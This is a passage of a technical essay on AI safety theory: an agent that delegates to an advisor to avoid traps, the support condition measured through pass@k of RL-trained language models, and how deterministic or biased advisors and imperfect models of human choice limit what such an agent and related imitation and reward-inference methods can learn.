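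The standard measure is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k responses is correct. If a single response is correct with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Pass@k is also the probability that an agent sees at least one correct response in k delegations. If each response is correct with probability p, pass@256 is 92% at p = 0.01 and 2.5% at p = 0.0001. When c of n responses are correct, researchers estimate pass@k as the probability that a random subset of k of the n responses contains a correct one. They usually average this estimate over all the problems in a test.

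Researchers sometimes call a problem unsolvable for a model when all 256 of its attempts fail. By the 3/n rule, 256 failures show only that p is below about 1.2%. An agent with a longer horizon might still obtain the right answer from that model.

The advisor's policy depends on the sampling settings as well as the model, so an estimate of ε made with one set of settings does not apply to another. Many of the studies below used a temperature of 0.6, which makes likely words more likely, and a top-p of 0.95, which excludes the least likely words once the others account for 95% of the probability. Suppose a model assigns three possible answers, each a single word, probabilities of 0.90, 0.07 and 0.03. At a temperature of 0.6, the third answer's probability falls to about 0.003, and the top-p rule then excludes that answer.

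### Does reinforcement learning narrow the range?

Developers often train language models with reinforcement learning that rewards correct final answers. This usually raises pass@1, the share of problems a model solves on the first attempt. Since 2025, researchers have disagreed about whether it also reduces the range of solutions the model will produce over many attempts.

*What Outcome RL Buys* (Shan Yang, 2026) summarises the original 2025 finding by Yue and colleagues that, given hundreds of attempts per problem, the model solved more problems before training than after it. The problems that only the trained model solved made up at most 1% of two mathematics tests. Liu and colleagues reported in the same year that longer training can enable a model to solve new problems.

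*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tracked a mathematics model through 20 passes over its training problems. Between the fifth pass and the last, the model's average pass@1 on two tests rose from 37.3% to 37.7%, while its pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. The extra training therefore made the model a worse advisor for an agent that needs to see the right answer only once.

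The same study also gives evidence that training can extend the range of problems a model can solve. After training, the model solved some problems that the original model had failed in all 256 attempts, but it failed a larger number that the original had solved. When the researchers trained only on problems the model had failed in each of eight attempts, pass@256 on difficult tests rose above its starting level. They conclude that the usual training focuses mostly on problems the model can already solve.

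In *AuXSpec* (2026), a project on writing formal specifications for computer programs, the model trained with reinforcement learning outperformed the earlier model at every number of attempts. Its pass@256, the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts, was 96.3%, compared with 85.7% before reinforcement learning. Only the trained model solved 33 of the problems, and only the earlier model solved one other. This is strong evidence against a general rule that reinforcement learning narrows the range of problems a model can solve. The earlier model may still have had some chance of solving the 33 problems, since a model with about a 1% chance of success per attempt can fail 256 times in a row.

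Shan Yang tested how often such apparent gains are real by comparing 20 trained models with their predecessors on physics and mathematics problems, with eight attempts each. Newly solved problems, minus those no longer solved, added at most 2.1 percentage points to the score on any test. Shan Yang also examined 121 cases in which a trained model had solved a physics problem that its predecessor had failed all eight times. With 56 more attempts, the predecessor solved 87 of them. After further checks, only three of the 121 remained as real differences in physics.

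Apparent losses can also be misleading. In *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real*, Chen Yang (2026) re-examined nine trained models that the original might overtake at large k. Only one showed a statistically supported reversal, and it was no longer significant after a correction for testing several models.

The limit on answer length also affected the comparison. One trained model stayed ahead of its predecessor when answers could be up to 8,000 tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word) but fell behind after many attempts when the limit was 32,000. At the shorter limit, 31% of the predecessor's answers were cut off and counted as wrong.

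Chen Yang tested models on 1,060 new competition problems, with 128 attempts at each and a limit of 32,000 tokens. After training, two small models clearly did better on the first attempt but worse over 128 attempts. One gained 7.6 percentage points on the first attempt and lost 2.0 over 128, while the other gained 11.4 and lost 2.1. The results did not support a loss in two larger models. Whether training narrows the range of problems a model can solve seems to depend on the model and how its developers trained it.

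### Small average changes and large individual losses

These averages matter less for the support condition than the model's chance of solving each problem. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) explains a falling pass@k by arguing that training makes success on some problems nearly certain while lowering the probability of solving others. Suppose a model solves one problem with probability 0.3 and another with probability 0.02, and training changes these probabilities to 0.9 and 0.0001. Average pass@1 rises from 16% to 45%, but average pass@256 falls from nearly 100% to 51%. The largest ε the model could support across both problems falls by a factor of 200, from 0.02 to 0.0001.

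Chen Yang found extreme cases of this kind. Before training, a model solved each of two competition problems in 14 out of 128 attempts. Afterwards, it solved one of them 105 times and never solved the other. Across the test, the trained models had no observed successes on 2% to 3% of the problems that the earlier models could solve, and these problems accounted for the whole loss at large k. The trained models usually repeated the same wrong answer, and they still failed on most of these problems even when given a long opening section of a correct solution.

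More attempts do not always recover the lost answers. *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside* (2026) tested a model on 33 problems it had stopped solving during training. The model failed all of them with up to 2,048 attempts each, so its chance of solving any one of them on a given attempt was probably below 0.15%. It solved all 33 problems in a matched comparison group within 64 attempts.

A possible cause is that training uses only a few responses to each problem at a time. If a model solves a problem 1% of the time, a group of eight responses contains no correct one in 92% of cases. Common training methods compare the responses within a group, so the model learns little or nothing about the problem when all eight are wrong. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) argues that the model may meanwhile drift towards a more common wrong answer, which makes the right one even less likely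 to appear in the next group. Similarly, the agent in the 90-delegation example goes wrong because it gives up on b before the advisor has had a realistic chance to show it.

The best way to divide test attempts among problems depends on what the designer wants to measure. Chen Yang calculated that adding problems helps more than adding attempts at each problem when the goal is to detect a change in the average. In one design, about a million responses had an 88% chance of detecting a real loss when spread over 4,000 problems, but only 49% when spread over 1,000. Estimating ε, however, requires many attempts in every state. If a model gives the best response to a prompt once in 1,000 attempts, a designer needs about 3,000 attempts at that prompt for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

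## When the advisor always gives the same answer

A deterministic advisor takes the same action every time it is in a given state. This makes it much easier to measure, because one observation in a state shows what it will always do there. If it takes the best action in every state, it satisfies the support condition for every ε below 1. If in even one state it takes an action that is safe but not the best, the best action there has probability zero, so the advisor cannot satisfy the condition for any ε.

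### When the one answer is best

Suppose every hypothesis on the agent's list describes a deterministic, ε-sane advisor. The agent's plan for each hypothesis is then what the advisor would do if that hypothesis were true. The agent delegates only when two hypotheses it hasn't ruled out predict different actions, and the advisor's choice always rules out at least one of them. With N hypotheses, the agent therefore delegates at most N − 1 times, and never twice in the same state. For ten hypotheses the limit is nine delegations, compared with a general limit of about 123,000 for ε = 0.05 and η = 0.001.

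Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022) note in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* that such quick elimination is impossible with a random advisor, because an unexpected action might be a rare one.

The agent can take over this advisor's work but cannot improve on it, because an advisor that takes a best action in every state already follows the optimal policy for every sufficiently long horizon.

### When the one answer is merely safe

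Suppose there are three actions, and the advisor always takes action a, which earns 0.6 per round. Of the remaining two, one earns 1 per round and the other is a trap, after which the agent earns nothing.

| Action | World 1 | World 2 | Advisor's probability in both worlds |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | earns 0.6 | earns 0.6 | 1 |
| b | earns 1 | trap | 0 |
| c | trap | earns 1 | 0 |

Action a is safe but not best, like postponing the upgrade in the earlier example. An agent that always takes it has a regret of 0.4 relative to the optimal policy, whatever the discount factor. It earns 400 fewer units of reward than that policy over 1,000 rounds and 400,000 fewer over a million.

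If the agent's list contains these two worlds, each paired with the real advisor, neither b nor c can pass the safety check. So the agent delegates forever, as it did with the advisor that always paused the machine. This list violates the theorem's assumptions because the advisor is not ε-sane in either world.

A designer who keeps to the assumptions might list three other hypotheses. Under one, b and c are both traps and the advisor always takes a. Under the other two, b or c is the best action, and the advisor takes it with probability 0.05 and otherwise takes a. If the agent starts with equal beliefs and a threshold of 1%, it drops the last two hypotheses after 90 delegations. From then on, it takes a without asking the advisor.

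The agent earns 0.6 per round with either list. More generally, as long as the hypothesis describing the real advisor is live, only the advisor's action can pass the check. The agent either takes that action itself or delegates to the advisor, who takes it, so the agent behaves like the advisor in every round.

### Why a cleverer algorithm would not help

World 2 is World 1 with b and c swapped, and the agent observes the same things in both until it tries b or c. So the world it is in cannot affect when it first tries one of them or which one it tries.

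Suppose the algorithm eventually tries b. From then on, it earns at most 1 per round in World 1 and nothing in World 2, an average of at most 0.5 over the two worlds. The same bound holds if it tries c. If it had kept taking a, it would have earned 0.6 in both worlds. No algorithm can therefore average more than 0.6 over the two worlds, so every algorithm has regret of at least 0.4 relative to the optimal policy in at least one of them. Copying the advisor gives regret of exactly 0.4 in both, so no algorithm has a lower worst-case regret.

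This is a milder form of the problem with the two-button machine, where the agent had no harmless action. If action a earned only 0.3, tossing a coin to choose between b and c would earn more on average, but the agent would enter the trap half the time.

The argument fails if the agent has other evidence about b and c, such as a warning label. To maximise its expected reward over a long horizon, the agent should try b once it is more than 60% sure that b is the good action, even though the risk of entering the trap may still be almost 40%. An ε-sane advisor that sometimes took b would let the agent avoid this risk.

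People who evaluate decision rules from past records face the same limit. *Rank Without an Oracle* (2026) describes two games in which one player always takes the same action in the records. The games differ only in what that player's other action would earn on average, 0.50 in one game and 0.55 in the other. Because the records look identical, any test based on them will pick the wrong game at least half the time in one of the two games, however many records there are. Such gaps are usually called deficient support, and according to *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support* (2020), they can make standard methods of learning from records fail catastrophically.

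### Easy to copy

Imitation learning is the study of programs that copy an expert from demonstrations without seeing any rewards. Theorists in this field measure regret relative to the expert's policy, and by that standard a deterministic expert is easy to learn from. In the example, an imitator has zero regret after seeing the advisor take action a once.

*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues, 2020) studies tasks with S states and episodes of H rounds, where each round gives at most one unit of reward. After n demonstrations, an imitator can copy a deterministic expert perfectly in any state the expert visited in the same round of a demonstration. It can make mistakes only in other states, where the expert spends at most about S/n of its time. A mistake can happen in any of the H rounds and can lose the reward from the rest of the episode,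 so the average loss is at most of order SH²/n.

A random expert is harder to copy because the imitator has to estimate frequencies. If the expert takes b 5% of the time, a record of 100 choices will typically contain b three to seven times. Rajaraman and colleagues proved that an imitator that reproduces the recorded frequencies still achieves nearly the same average loss, because overestimates and underestimates cancel on average.

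In a single run, they may not cancel out. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) derives bounds that hold with high probability when the expert follows one of M candidate policies. The table omits constant factors and, in the last cell, a smaller term. R is the maximum total reward in an episode.

| Result | Deterministic expert | Random expert |
|---|---|---|
| Average loss (Rajaraman and colleagues) | SH²/n | SH² log n / n |
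| Loss with high probability (Foster and colleagues) | R log M / n | √(σ² log M / n) |

Reducing the second bound to a tenth takes ten times as many demonstrations with a deterministic expert and 100 times as many with a random one. Foster and colleagues also constructed problems with only two candidate policies in which any imitator loses an amount of order σ/√n with probability at least 1/8. They suspect that the faster average rate for random experts holds only in problems with few states and actions.

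The quantity σ² measures how much the expert's choices vary in value. In each round, the value of the chosen action may differ from the expert's average value in that state, where both values assume that the expert continues to act afterwards. Squaring these differences, averaging them over the expert's choices and adding them up over the episode gives σ². It is zero if the expert is deterministic or chooses at random among equally valuable actions.

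If σ² is zero, an agent restricted to actions that the expert sometimes takes will earn exactly what the expert earns. Kosoy's agent therefore needs the same variation that slows an imitator down to surpass its advisor. In World 1, an advisor that took b 5% of the time would be harder to imitate accurately, but the agent would need to see b only once to earn 1 per round.

### Limits of the comparison

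These worst-case rates do not improve even if the imitator can act for itself and ask what the expert would do in the states it reaches, because both sets of lower bounds still hold. But if the imitator knows how the environment works, the H² for deterministic experts can be reduced to H^(3/2), as Rajaraman, Han and colleagues (2021) showed in *Provably Breaking the Quadratic Error Compounding Barrier in Imitation Learning, Optimally*.

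In *Provable Benefits of Regularization*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) achieved an error proportional to 1/n even with random experts. Their modified objective penalises both departures from a reference policy and large values of the reward function the imitator infers, so the result does not contradict the slower rate for ordinary imitation.

A deterministic expert can be hard to copy when actions are continuous, like the angle of a steering wheel. The imitator never reproduces such an action exactly, and small deviations can build up. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) gives a lower bound on the error that can grow by 5% per round until it reaches a ceiling. Over 100 rounds, that would multiply a small error by about 130. One response is to round the actions to a finite set. *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* (Cao and Xie, 2026)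 shows that the rounding errors stay manageable if the system is stable and the expert's policy is smooth.

An imitator can also outperform a random expert if the randomness consists only of errors. Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, consider an expert that follows a good policy most of the time but otherwise acts at random. The number of recorded demonstrations needed to learn the good policy can grow exponentially with the length of the task. With a 10% error rate over 100 rounds, the exponential factor is about 46,000. If the good policy is deterministic and the errors are not too frequent or concentrated, an imitator avoids this growth by asking the expert about the states that the imitator itself reaches.

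In one experiment, a program learned to add 31 numbers modulo 7 from an expert that had a 20% chance of going wrong at each step. The new method reached perfect accuracy, while existing methods learned nothing in over a million interactions. The new method works here because the expert's usual action is the right one. In the three-action example, the advisor's usual action is a, so an agent that treated the advisor's other actions as errors would always choose a and earn 0.6 per round.

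### Randomness and uncertainty

An agent may think the advisor is equally likely to take action a or b because the advisor tosses a coin, or because the advisor always takes the same action and the agent doesn't know which. The agent's forecast for the next delegation is the same in both cases, but only the coin-tossing advisor can be expected to show it both actions. With a deterministic advisor, the agent learns from the first answer which action the advisor takes, and then sees only that action again.

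Kosoy's algorithm distinguishes the two cases by checking each live hypothesis separately. Both actions pass if the only live hypothesis is a coin toss between them, but neither passes if the hypotheses are "always a" and "always b", even though each action still has an average probability of one half. Adding more deterministic advisors to the list of hypotheses therefore does not help the agent see a new action.

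Cohen and colleagues use a graded version of this rule in an agent that aims to match its advisor. For each action, the agent finds the lowest probability that any plausible model of the advisor assigns to it. It takes the action with that probability, and asks the advisor with the probability left over from all the actions. Suppose one model gives actions a and b probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and another gives them 0.6 and 0.4. The agent takes a with probability 0.6 and b with probability 0.1, and asks with probability 0.3. As it learns which model is right, it asks less often, but its actions remain as random as the advisor's.

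### Variation across states and people

A deterministic advisor may act differently in states that are alike in every way that matters. Suppose the ten identically wired machines from the earlier example now have the actions a, b and c, and the advisor takes a on nine of them and b on the tenth. The agent can still apply what it learns on one machine to the rest, so it knows that b is not the trap on any of them. The swap argument no longer applies, because exchanging b and c would change what the agent sees on the tenth machine.

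Kosoy's algorithm would still not take b on the other nine machines, because the advisor never takes b there. The designer could treat all ten machines as a single state. If each round then uses one of them at random, the advisor appears to take b with probability 0.1. But if the machines are wired differently and the advisor knows it, merging them could lead the agent into a trap on nine machines out of ten.

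*Counterfactual Learning with General Data-generating Policies* (2022) describes how to use such variation in records of past decisions. Suppose a clinic treats every patient whose risk score is above 50 and nobody else. Patients with scores of 49 and 51 are similar but receive different decisions, so their results can be compared. This works only near the cutoff, since every patient with a score of 80 is treated. The method has another drawback for an agent that must avoid traps, because an expert may have put the cutoff exactly where an action becomes dangerous.

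An advisor can vary its actions without choosing them at random. In *Exploration Scavenging*, Langford, Strehl and Wortman showed that records from a deterministic policy can be enough to evaluate another policy if the first policy ignored the circumstances of each decision and tried every action often enough. An advisor that rotated through several safe actions on a fixed schedule would show the agent all of them.

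Differences among people, such as those among the surgeons who each keep to one technique, help the agent only if it encounters more than one of them. The agent could observe these differences by consulting several advisors.

### Signs of the problem in practice

A deterministic advisor takes the same action every time the agent delegates in a given state. If the agent thinks this action might be best, it usually stops delegating early, and its rewards level off at the advisor's average. If the agent knows that a better action exists but not which one, it may keep delegating without learning anything.

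When an advisor always gives the same answer, the agent stops delegating early and its performance levels off at the advisor's, whether or not that answer is the best action. A test of how closely the agent matches its advisor gives a perfect score in both cases. The designer needs independent knowledge of the best action to tell them apart, just as they do to estimate ε.

A language model's sampling settings alone can cause the problem. A model that always picks the most likely next word always gives the same answer to the same prompt, so its pass@256 equals its pass@1, even if random sampling would occasionally produce a better answer.

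## When the advisor is biased

An advisor is biased if its errors are always in the same direction. Averaging many observations tends to cancel random errors, but not biased ones. If an advisor's estimates of an action's value are randomly off by 0.1, too high as often as too low, the average of 100 estimates is typically off by about 0.01. If every estimate is 0.1 too low, the average is also 0.1 too low, however many estimates there are.

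The same is true of choices. In Kosoy's three-action example, where the agent repeats the advisor's most frequent choice, a split of 52.5 to 47.5 in favour of the best action required about 2,200 delegations. If the advisor slightly overrates the other harmless action, the split reverses. The agent then still has about a 41% chance of picking the best action by luck after 21 delegations, but after 2,200 it picks the wrong one 99% of the time.

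Learners also make mistakes, but these diminish over time. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* considers a program that watches a person whose average loss per round shrinks to zero. If there is only one state, the program can copy the person's previous action and lose at most about one unit more in total than the person does. The paper also proves that watching such a learner may reveal only which action is best, and not, for example, how much better it is than the others. A biased advisor's average loss does not shrink, so a program that copies the advisor keeps losing too.

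Bias can break either of the two requirements for an ε-sane advisor. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, simulated one bias of each kind on a small grid. The demonstrator could end at a distant goal or at a nearer waypoint with a smaller reward. Lava on some squares trapped the demonstrator if it entered, and 30% of moves went in an unintended direction. A short-sighted demonstrator strongly preferred the waypoint. One that underestimated the random moves preferred the goal, even where the route was dangerous and the waypoint was close and safe. An agent advised by the short-sighted demonstrator might never see the best action, while an agent advised by the overconfident one might conclude that a dangerous route was safe.

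### A best action the advisor fears

Suppose b is the best action, but the advisor wrongly believes it leads into a trap and never takes it. The agent will not take b either, for the same reasons as with a habitual advisor. Either b fails the safety check, or the agent delegates so many times without seeing the advisor take b that it drops the hypotheses in which b is the only best action.

However, a fearful advisor doesn't always look habitual. It may fear only b out of 20 actions and choose freely among the other 19. The agent then finds the best of the 19, and its regret per round relative to the optimal policy is the difference between b's reward and that action's reward. If b earns 1 per round, the agent loses 2% of the attainable value when the next-best action earns 0.98, and half when it earns 0.5.

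The advisor may also avoid b because it does not know that b is available. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) examines what happens when a robot is wrong about which options a person had. In one example, a shopper cannot judge the cheaper of two packages on its merits and buys the other. A robot that doesn't realise this concludes that the shopper values flashy packaging. In the most extreme case, a mistake about the options leads the robot towards the opposite of what the person wants. Kosoy's agent would make a similar mistake by treating the advisor's ignorance of b as a warning about b.

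An advisor can know that an action is best and still never take it. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) models people who discount a reward d days away by a factor such as 1/(1 + d). They would take $100 today over $110 tomorrow, but they prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30. When the 30th day comes, they change their minds and take the $100.

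The machine upgrade from an earlier section shows how this can violate the support condition. The machine earns 0.9 per round. Upgrading stops it for nine rounds, after which it earns 1 per round. An advisor that discounts by 1/(1 + d), with d in rounds, and looks 10,000 rounds ahead would rather upgrade in 100 rounds than never, but would rather never upgrade than upgrade now. After 100 rounds, it faces the same comparison and postpones the upgrade again. The advisor always intends to upgrade later, but the agent never sees it do so.

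### A harmful action the advisor trusts

Suppose that a earns 0.9 per round, while b earns 1 but has a 1% chance, each time anyone uses it, of leaving the agent with no earnings from then on. Action b is unsafe because each use lowers the expected long-term value by about 1%. The advisor believes that b is harmless and takes it 5% of the time. During one delegation, the advisor takes b and the loss doesn't occur.

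An ε-sane advisor never takes an unsafe action, so every hypothesis in which b is unsafe gives the advisor zero probability of taking b. Once the agent sees the advisor take b, Bayes' rule reduces its belief in all of these hypotheses to zero, however strongly it believed them before. The advisor's survival adds almost no evidence that b is safe, because an advisor facing a 1% risk would survive 99% of the time.

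The agent can now take b in every round, and it will, because b earns more than a. The probability of ruin within 100 rounds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. At γ = 0.9999, always taking b has a value of about 0.01, compared with 0.9 for always taking a.

The advisor takes b in only one round out of 20, so acting alone it would have a much lower risk of ruin, about 5% over the same 100 rounds. The agent does worse because it regularly makes the mistake that the advisor makes only occasionally.

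The agent is unlikely to discover the mistake in time. It would need to survive about 300 uses of b to be 95% confident that the risk per use is below 1%. If the risk is 1%, it has only a 5% chance of surviving that many. The advisor may have come to trust b in good faith, since someone who uses b 50 times at that risk has about a 60% chance of never seeing it fail. People are also prone to this kind of error, and Hong and colleagues cite research showing that people overestimate their control over random events.

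### A trap entered once in a billion rounds

Michael Cohen, the first author of *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, raised this weakness with Kosoy in an online discussion in February 2021. He described a trap that the demonstrator enters with a probability of one in a billion, and asked whether it was right that nothing limited the agent's probability of entering it. Kosoy confirmed this, explaining that the 2019 paper assumes the advisor takes unsafe actions with a probability of exactly zero.

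A probability of one in a billion is enough to pass the algorithm's safety check, so even a correct hypothesis would not protect the agent here. The agent could still enter the trap by following the plan for a false hypothesis.

Kosoy added that the result would be straightforward to extend to an advisor that takes unsafe actions with a small probability δ, provided δ is far below ε. Kosoy did not publish a proof of this extension, and later in the discussion mentioned having worked out the details only for an advisor that never takes unsafe actions. The nearest published result is in the 2017 essay on catastrophe mitigation, which allows a positive δ only in states that are already dangerous. MIRI lists that work among the results not included in the 2019 paper.

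By a rough calculation, δ might have to be far smaller than ε. With ten hypotheses, ε = 0.05 and η = 0.001, Kosoy's general limit on the expected number of delegations is about 123,000. If a similar limit held for a positive δ, then δ would have to be below about one in 12 million to keep the advisor's own risk of an unsafe action below 1% over that many delegations. The agent might need far fewer delegations in practice, which would allow a larger δ.

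Such an extension would help with rare slips but not with bias. The advisor in the ruin example takes b 5% of the time because it believes b is good, so its δ is as large as a well-informed advisor's ε could be. Suppose the designer assumes that an advisor takes b with probability 0.05 if b is best and 0.001 if b is unsafe, and that the agent initially considers the two cases equally likely. After the advisor has taken b twice in 40 delegations and survived, the agent's odds are about 380 to 1 that b is safe. The agent takes a little longer to trust b than before, but the outcome is the same.

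Cohen was mainly interested in the ratio between the agent's risk and the advisor's when the designer has no bound on either. Kosoy replied that a designer needs to know δ and ε to obtain the best regret bound. Without that knowledge, the designer could let the assumed ε shrink as the horizon grows, but more slowly than 1 − γ. For example, the assumed ε could be the square root of 1 − γ, which is 0.01 at γ = 0.9999 and 0.001 at γ = 0.999999. The assumption then becomes true once the horizon is long enough, and the agent's regret relative to the optimal policy still goes to zero. However, the designer cannot calculate a bound for any particular horizon.

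In the 2017 setting, where only the advisor sees the rewards, Kosoy could relate the two risks, but not as a ratio. The advisor's risk in each round is at most roughly e^(−β), and the agent's risk over a horizon of t rounds is at most roughly t^(2/3)/β. When both t and β are 1,000, the first bound is less than 10^(−400) and the second is 0.1, so even an extremely careful advisor may leave the agent with a rather weak guarantee. Kosoy attributed the need for stronger assumptions to a more ambitious goal than that of Cohen's agent, which only had to imitate its advisor.

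### Biased choices mistaken for noise

An agent can misread a biased advisor even if the advisor takes every action from time to time. Each of the agent's hypotheses combines a possible world with a rule for how the advisor chooses actions. If that rule is always the Boltzmann formula, which makes better actions exponentially more likely, the agent can explain a frequent choice only by supposing that the action is valuable. It then mistakes the advisor's bias for a fact about the world.

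Most research on this problem concerns programs that try to infer what a person wants, whereas the agent in Kosoy's 2019 paper already sees the rewards and needs to find out which actions are safe. Both use someone's choices to learn what the actions are worth, so a wrong model of how that person chooses distorts what they learn in the same way.

In *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, Laidlaw and Dragan describe someone who walks to work by route A four days in a row, although route B is better. Given the value of each route and the four earlier choices, a Boltzmann model still assigns a high probability to route B on the fifth day, because it treats the choices as independent.

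If the program does not know which route is better, the same assumption makes it overconfident. Suppose one route is worth 0.1 more than the other and β is 20. Each time the person chooses route A, the program multiplies the odds that A is better by e², or about 7.4, so four choices raise the odds from even to about 3,000 to 1. If the person chose a route once and then kept to it, the four choices provide only as much evidence as one, and the odds should be about 7.4 to 1.

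Laidlaw and Dragan's alternative assigns probabilities to whole policies. Each policy's probability starts out proportional to the exponential of β times the policy's expected value. They tested this model on recordings of people playing Overcooked, a game in which two players cook and deliver soup. The Boltzmann model predicted the players' actions no better than chance in any of three kitchens. The new model did nearly as well as a model trained on many recordings of human play, although it could learn a player's habits only from the current game, which lasted less than three minutes.

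Laidlaw and Dragan point out that if a model cannot explain people's behaviour when the rewards are known, it cannot be used to infer unknown rewards from that behaviour. Their own model still assumes that people are probably close to optimal, so a designer who used it would start by assigning a very low probability to the advisor being seriously biased.

A program can do better if its hypotheses include the bias. Evans and colleagues gave their program three trips by one person, two to a doughnut shop and one to a vegetarian café. Using a model without time inconsistency, the program inferred that the person preferred doughnuts and treated the café visit as noise. Using a model that allowed for temptation, it assigned a 59% probability to a preference for the café, not much above one half, because both explanations fit the trips fairly well. In another example, a detour could mean that someone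 was avoiding the doughnut shop, or that they were heading for a noodle shop and did not know it was closed.

*Human irrationality* (2021) compares the harm from irrational choices with the harm from misunderstanding them. The researchers simulated people with various kinds of irrationality and had a program infer their preferences. The program's inferences varied in quality between kinds of irrationality when it had the correct model of each, but they worsened far more when it assumed that everyone was Boltzmann-rational with a β of 10. In one example, a person who could look at most four steps ahead saw only the reward at the bottom of a grid and went there. The program inferred that the reward at the top could not be much larger. It would similarly infer from a short-sighted advisor's behaviour that upgrading the machine was not worthwhile.

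### What choices alone cannot settle

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows that an agent cannot learn both the advisor's bias and the nature of the world from the advisor's choices alone, even if it knows the advisor's policy perfectly. The paper treats a policy as the result of applying a "planner", the procedure that turns rewards into actions, to a reward function. If the planner can be anything, every reward function is compatible with every policy. For example, someone who always presses *a* might want what *a* brings and pursue it competently, or want the opposite and pursue it in exactly the wrong way.

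Armstrong and Mindermann argue that having a program prefer the simplest explanation does not solve the problem. Given any planner and reward function that fit a policy, reversing both produces another pair that fits equally well and is about as simple. Some of the simplest explanations are absurd, such as that the person wants nothing and follows a fixed rule, or that they value each action they take for its own sake. The argument about simplicity is only partly formal, because the length of a description depends on the language used to write it.

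Without further assumptions, some reward function that fits the evidence will give the program at least half the largest possible regret relative to the optimal policy, whatever the program does. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the program needs "normative assumptions" about what people want or how they plan, which it cannot derive from observations. They infer that people share such assumptions, because people often agree about when someone is being irrational.

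The two-button machine has the same ambiguity. The advisor may press a because a is harmless and the advisor wants to protect the machine, or because a is harmful and the advisor wants to break the machine. If the damage takes a year to show, the agent observes the same things in both cases until then. Kosoy's requirement that the advisor take only safe actions excludes the second case, so it works as a normative assumption.

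### How accurate the model has to be

Even with suitable assumptions, no model of a real person will be exactly right. Hong and colleagues proved that, in tasks with continuous actions, a small error in the model can cause a large error in the inferred rewards. Given any set of recorded choices and any level of model error, however small, they could construct a person who differed from the model by less than that level, but whose inferred rewards had a squared error of more than half the maximum possible. They consider this unlikely in practice, since the constructed person departs from the model at exactly the recorded actions.

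They also proved a more encouraging result. It requires the logarithm of each action's probability to be a sufficiently curved concave function of the unknown reward parameters, with a constant c that measures the curvature. Then

average squared error in the reward parameters ≤ (2/c) × D

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions, between the person's choices and the model's. Halving D halves the bound. Hong and colleagues found that many natural biases satisfy the curvature requirement, although they also give a simple navigation task in which it fails.

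D is an average over the states the person visits, so it can be small even if the model is badly wrong about a rare emergency. It is infinite if, in some state the person visits, they may take an action that has zero probability under the model. This happens in the ruin example, where the advisor takes b but the hypothesis that describes the world correctly gives b zero probability.

The planning horizon matters as well. For someone with false beliefs about what follows each action, Hong and colleagues show that

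D ≤ 2|A|RΔ / (1 − γ)²

where |A| is the number of actions, R is the largest possible reward and Δ measures the largest error in those beliefs. With three actions, R = 1 and Δ = 0.001, the right-hand side is 0.6 at γ = 0.9 and 600,000 at γ = 0.9999. The true divergence may be much smaller, but the bound gives no reassurance over the long horizons that Kosoy's theorem requires.

Hong and colleagues also collected data from ten people who steered a simulated spacecraft towards a landing pad. The players did not allow properly for gravity and tended to crash before they had moved far enough sideways. As the researchers gradually changed their model from near-optimal play to a copy of the players' behaviour, the program's estimate of the pad's position improved. This supports the more encouraging result, but the program had to infer only one number, and the researchers built the accurate model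 from the players' own data. A designer who has to guess an advisor's bias does not have such a model.

### Giving suspect choices less weight

Some recent work tries to identify biased choices one at a time. Developers often train language models on people's judgements of which of two responses is better, and usually assume the same β for every judgement. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, have a second language model estimate the probability D_f that a judgement reflects a cognitive bias. They then set

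β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(θ − D_f)))

where θ is the level of suspicion at which β falls to one half and k controls how sharply it falls. If k is 10 and θ is 0.5, a judgement with a D_f of 0.1 gets a β of 0.98, while one with a D_f of 0.9 gets a β of 0.02 and has almost no influence.

D_f depends on the response the person chose as well as the question. Someone who gives a sound answer to a question that misleads most people therefore keeps their full influence. Horter and colleagues tested the method on data in which the biased answer won three out of four comparisons. The resulting models preferred unbiased answers more often than models without the adjustment, and did no worse on unrelated tasks.

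Horter and colleagues created the biased judgements from test questions with known answers, so the results do not show how well the method handles real people's biases. The method also needs some independent knowledge of the right answers, which they used to choose k and θ. For the larger of their two datasets, they corrected the second model with 20 labelled examples of each bias.

A similar adjustment could help an agent whose advisor trusts a harmful action. If the agent suspected a bias, it could treat the advisor's choice of b as only weak evidence that b is safe, and keep the hypotheses in which b is unsafe. The adjustment would help less if the advisor feared the best action. In the experiments, a quarter of the judgements still favoured the right answer and could be learned from once the biased ones had lost their influence, but an advisor that never takes b provides no such examples.

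### An advisor with mistaken beliefs

A corollary in Kosoy's 2017 essay, *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, covers an advisor that acts sensibly on mistaken beliefs. The advisor need only be β-rational relative to those beliefs for the agent to become optimal relative to them as the horizon grows.

The agent must initially treat the advisor's beliefs as calibrated. With no other evidence, learning that the advisor considers something 90% likely would make the agent consider it 90% likely too. Suppose action a earns 0.6 per round, action b either earns 1 or leads into a trap, and the advisor is 90% sure that b earns 1. By the advisor's beliefs, b is worth 0.9 on average, so the agent takes it. Agents like this one do earn 0.9 on average if advisors this confident are right nine times out of ten. But if the advisors are right only half the time, the agents average 0.5 and would have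 done better to take a. The corollary applies in both cases, because it calculates value from the advisor's beliefs.

Kosoy proves a stronger result for cases where an agent could safely learn which environment it is in, out of those the advisor considers possible. The agent's regret relative to the optimal policy then goes to zero in each of those environments. The advisor can be badly wrong about how likely each environment is, as long as it does not rule out the true one.

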